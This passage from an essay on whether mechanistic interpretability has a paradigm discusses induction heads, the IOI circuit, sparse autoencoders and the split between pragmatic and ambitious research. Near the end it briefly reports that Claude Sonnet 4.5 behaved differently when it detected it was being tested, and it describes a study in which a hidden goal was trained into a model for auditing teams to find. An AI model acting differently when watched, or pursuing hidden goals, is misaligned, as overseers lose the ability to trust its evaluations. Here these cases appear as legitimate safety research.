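Shai guessed that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic usually mean that it has no *good* paradigm. Another reader preferred that wording, and had argued for the claim in 2024 by scoring the field's main theoretical ideas on their evidence, their generality and the further work they make possible. The 2021 framework for transformer circuits, which introduced induction heads, scored highest, but it describes models at too low a level, much like a full account of an animal's chemistry that doesn't reveal its goals. Superposition scored well on generality and further work but less well on evidence. The idea that features are directions scored lowest, partly because it makes few predictions that can clearly fail. When researchers find no direction for a property, they can blame the data or decide that the property was never a feature.

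Kuhn's later view is compatible with both sides, because he came to think that only a mature field has the kind of paradigm that makes researchers nearly certain of solving the next puzzle. Interpretability can have a paradigm in Sharkey's sense and still lack that certainty, as the inconsistent results from different SAEs show. Sharkey doubts that whether the field has a paradigm much affects what anyone should do.

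The argument also leaves open the status of the three results, because both sides are discussing what Kuhn called the disciplinary matrix. Sharkey defines a paradigm as a set of concepts, theories, methods and standards, and leaves out exemplars. In his history, he gives the toy model of superposition a leading part but never mentions induction heads or the IOI circuit. In their short history, Barez and colleagues instead describe interpretability moving into language models with induction heads and IOI, followed by SAEs. If researchers share the three results as exemplars, they do not agree on which of them shaped the field.

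In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin with a real dispute in which two groups gave seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of how the same model performs an algorithmic task. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect criteria from four philosophical accounts, including Kuhn's list of accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. They then assess four methods, including SAEs and circuit analysis, and conclude that current work often neglects simplicity, unification and general laws.

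They give unification a precise meaning. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, they compute

log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))],

which measures how much E connects the observations, beyond predicting each one separately. For data already in hand they call this co-explanation, and unification is its average over the data that might have been observed. Suppose E gives each of two behaviours a probability of 1/2. If E treats them as unrelated, the probability of both is 1/4 and the score is log 1 = 0. If E traces both to one mechanism, so that they occur together or not at all, the probability of both is 1/2 and the score is log 2 ≈ 0.69.

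The original IOI circuit would score low on this measure because it explains a single behaviour. Merullo and colleagues found that a second task uses most of the same heads, and a result like that would raise the score.

The lack of general laws is a more serious difference from Kuhn's cases, where a law such as f = ma connects the problems. The nearest equivalents in interpretability are the 2021 formulas for attention heads, which hold for any transformer, whatever it has learned. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call interpretability "largely a qualitative science" that depends more on human judgement than on compact principles. They have a reason to notice the gap because they are promoting a mathematical theory of their own, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi reached much the same conclusion from philosophy. Exemplars can still guide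 new work without a law, as the greater-than circuit shows, but it is harder to tell whether two solutions are cases of the same thing.

### Two communities and one name

One reader of Sharkey's post complained that his history left out explainable AI, and asked why mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly ignore work from outside their community. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, had already traced this problem through the history of the word "mechanistic", and found four uses of it. The strictest covers only research that explains a network's behaviour by causal mechanisms inside it, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two are cultural, and cover either work by members of one community or all research on AI interpretability.

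Chris Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. This approach was new in computer vision, but researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analysing neurons, attention heads and internal representations since about 2016. When Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, many of the people it attracted came from outside NLP and were worried about the risks of AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many NLP researchers never saw it.

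NLP researchers then complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing old methods and ignoring about five years of literature. Saphra and Wiegreffe give an example of how the label "mechanistic interpretability" was applied. In his guide to the field, Nanda attributed activation patching to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, but classed only the technique, not the paper, as mechanistic interpretability. Two other groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

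Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that in 2018 and 2019, researchers found that poorly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. The complaint grew stronger in 2025, when SAE researchers ran into a similar problem with random networks. Anyone who knew the older work would have had reason to test SAEs on random networks from the start.

The complaint does not apply equally to the three results. Patching predates the IOI study, so researchers who use patching are not necessarily following that study. The complaint is weaker against induction heads. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that earlier researchers had described single attention heads with predictable behaviour, while the new work explained how pairs of heads interact, which excited NLP researchers too. They add that the circuits framework has inspired NLP researchers. An exemplar also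 need not be the first of its kind. Kuhn observed that textbooks routinely cut short the history of their science, as do guides to interpretability that begin in 2021.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe incentives like those in Fujimura's study of cancer research. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had given the field millions of dollars. Students wanted advisers who worked on it. NLP researchers increasingly adopted the word "mechanistic" for work they might have done anyway, which is another reason to distrust counts based on that word. Both authors come from the NLP side and so have a stake in the dispute, but they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda and credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

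### The SAE "bubble"

The argument that researchers followed fashion is easiest to make for SAEs. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that Anthropic's 2023 results inspired a "flurry" of follow-up work. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher, emphasises a different cause in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, writing that "a lot of this was due to Neel Nanda's charisma" and to the number of excited young people Nanda was mentoring. He also mentions Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one SAE feature.

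One mentor's enthusiasm can explain only part of this. The eleven pieces of follow-up work that Saphra and Wiegreffe list include work from OpenAI and EleutherAI, an open research group, as well as from Nanda's colleagues at Google DeepMind. Garriga-Alonso says he did not follow the excitement at its height in 2024, so he did not see first-hand what caused it. Some of his history is also imprecise. He dates the invention of SAEs to 2023, a year after Sharkey's first tests, and he overstates the Google DeepMind team's announcement when he writes that it was stopping work on SAEs.

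Garriga-Alonso says people now tell him that SAEs don't work and imply that he should do something else, which he considers an overcorrection. This is what a reverse bandwagon would look like, with researchers leaving because others have left. The Google DeepMind team, by contrast, ran its own tests first. To see which was more common, we could check whether groups that later dropped SAEs reported failures of their own or only cited DeepMind's.

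His defence of SAEs is mostly technical. They explain only about 80% of the variance in a model's activations, but researchers can use the error terms that Marks and colleagues introduced to check whether a circuit depends on the rest. He thinks the result on random networks may be due more to weak automatic feature descriptions than to SAEs themselves. He would try letting an SAE use earlier tokens to choose its features, or training that choice by reinforcement learning. SAEs had not helped him in his own research, so he had no obvious personal reason to defend them.

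Garriga-Alonso also suggests that SAEs might start working if researchers replaced the picture of features in the toy model of superposition. For example, concepts might be points between a few extreme cases instead of directions. The toy model and SAEs became popular together, but researchers can abandon one without the other. Garriga-Alonso would keep SAEs and consider giving up the theory behind them. Sharkey and his collaborators moved away from SAEs but tested parameter decomposition on the toy model.

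### Statements and choices

Kuhn thought that scientists could talk well about the hypotheses behind a current project but were little better than laymen at describing the foundations of their field. We should expect this if people learn from exemplars without being able to state the rules. A researcher's opinion on whether interpretability has a paradigm is therefore weak evidence about whether induction heads or the IOI circuit serve as exemplars.

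Sharkey also has an interest in how the field's history is told, since his account of two waves leads to his own team's method and his post ends by inviting people to join the work. His criticism of SAEs deserves more weight than his hopes for their successor, because he helped to introduce SAEs. Researchers' choices of what to work on are better evidence than their statements, because a wrong choice wastes months or years of their time. But employers and funders influence those choices too.

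The clearest example of researchers choosing what to work on is the turn to "pragmatic interpretability", as Nanda and colleagues called it in 2025. Barez and colleagues describe this approach as doing whatever seems most likely to help the development of advanced AI go well, and measuring progress on proxy tasks that researchers can test on current models. Nanda and colleagues argue that this does not require a full understanding of the model. Researchers may use any method, including those that don't involve looking inside the network.

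Barez and colleagues give an example from Anthropic, where safety evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were hard to interpret because the model behaved differently when it detected signs that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that they could use to suppress this awareness, and then observed what the model did. If they had followed the IOI approach, they would have tried to find which components detect the test and how those components change the answer. They didn't need that explanation because they only needed to see how the model behaved.

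In a second example, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and had several teams try to discover it. As with the toy model, the researchers knew the answer because they had put it there. This resemblance is poor evidence that the toy model influenced the experiment, since scientists in many fields test their methods on problems whose answers they planted themselves.

Leo Gao made the opposing case, for "ambitious" interpretability, in the same year. Barez and colleagues summarise it as the view that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures in future systems. Gao would start with loose measures of success, such as whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and adopt stricter ones as methods improve. The IOI study had applied checks of this kind, and Gao's proposal to tighten them fits the second test for an exemplar.

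Simon and colleagues, writing mostly from outside mechanistic interpretability, reported in April 2026 that the field had recently split into an ambitious camp and a pragmatic one. Barez and colleagues divide interpretability into six orientations, which they say can overlap. The aims in the table are theirs, and the last column is inferred from the studies that each kind of work builds on.

| Orientation | Aim | Use of the three results |
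|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer without needing a full explanation | Little, since any method that works will do |
| Ambitious | Explain a model's computation completely | Stricter versions of the IOI study's tests |
| Developmental | Explain how mechanisms and abilities form in training | Induction heads and the toy model's jumps as cases to explain |
| Across time | Predict and influence what a model will learn | Some, through studies of when mechanisms form |
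| Introspective | Train models to report on their own internal processes | Little beyond general methods for checking the reports |
| Automated | Find and explain features and circuits by software | Automated circuit search, and SAEs that grew out of work on superposition |

Causal experiments are the most widely shared practice. Barez and colleagues recommend patching even for introspective work. If a model reports that it used a certain fact, they suggest replacing the fact internally and checking whether the answer changes. But patching is older than the IOI study, so this agreement on method does not show that the six groups share an exemplar.

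Three of the orientations (ambitious, developmental and automated) draw clearly on the old results but ask different questions about them. A developmental researcher wants to know why an induction head appears suddenly, and an ambitious one wants to know whether it explains the whole behaviour. Kuhn's account allows for this, because people can learn from the same solved problem and pursue different aims. The pragmatic camp is harder to include in a shared paradigm. Its members may have learned from the IOI circuit, but they no longer use it to judge whether a problem is solved. This limits the exemplars to part of the field, but it doesn't show that they were only a fashion, because researchers can stop working on a type of problem without showing that the earlier results were wrong.

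### Use after the pioneers moved on

In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe predicted that if people concerned with AI safety turned away from mechanistic interpretability, many researchers might leave and some funding might disappear, but others would probably continue. The pragmatic turn provides partial evidence on that prediction, and therefore on the fifth test, which is whether use continues after the originators move on. The evidence is only partial because the people who turned pragmatic still work on AI safety and often still study models' internals.

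Nanda helped write the induction-heads papers, so at least one originator has changed direction, but other people have kept using the results. Simon and colleagues name induction heads among the discoveries that have already prompted mathematical work on learning, and Lavie and colleagues added a theory of the first head in June 2026. Zhang, Zheng, Seth and their colleagues all published new work on the IOI circuit in 2026. Researchers developing parameter decomposition still test it on the toy model. All three results have done well on the fifth test so far.

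But SAEs have lasted too, even though they are the best candidate for a fashion. Anthropic extended its feature circuits during 2025, and Barez and colleagues cite 2026 research that uses SAE features to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. After so short a time, the fact that a method has lasted is weak evidence that it is more than a fashion. A doctoral student who started working on SAEs in 2024 would probably still be publishing about them in 2026, whatever she had come to think of them.
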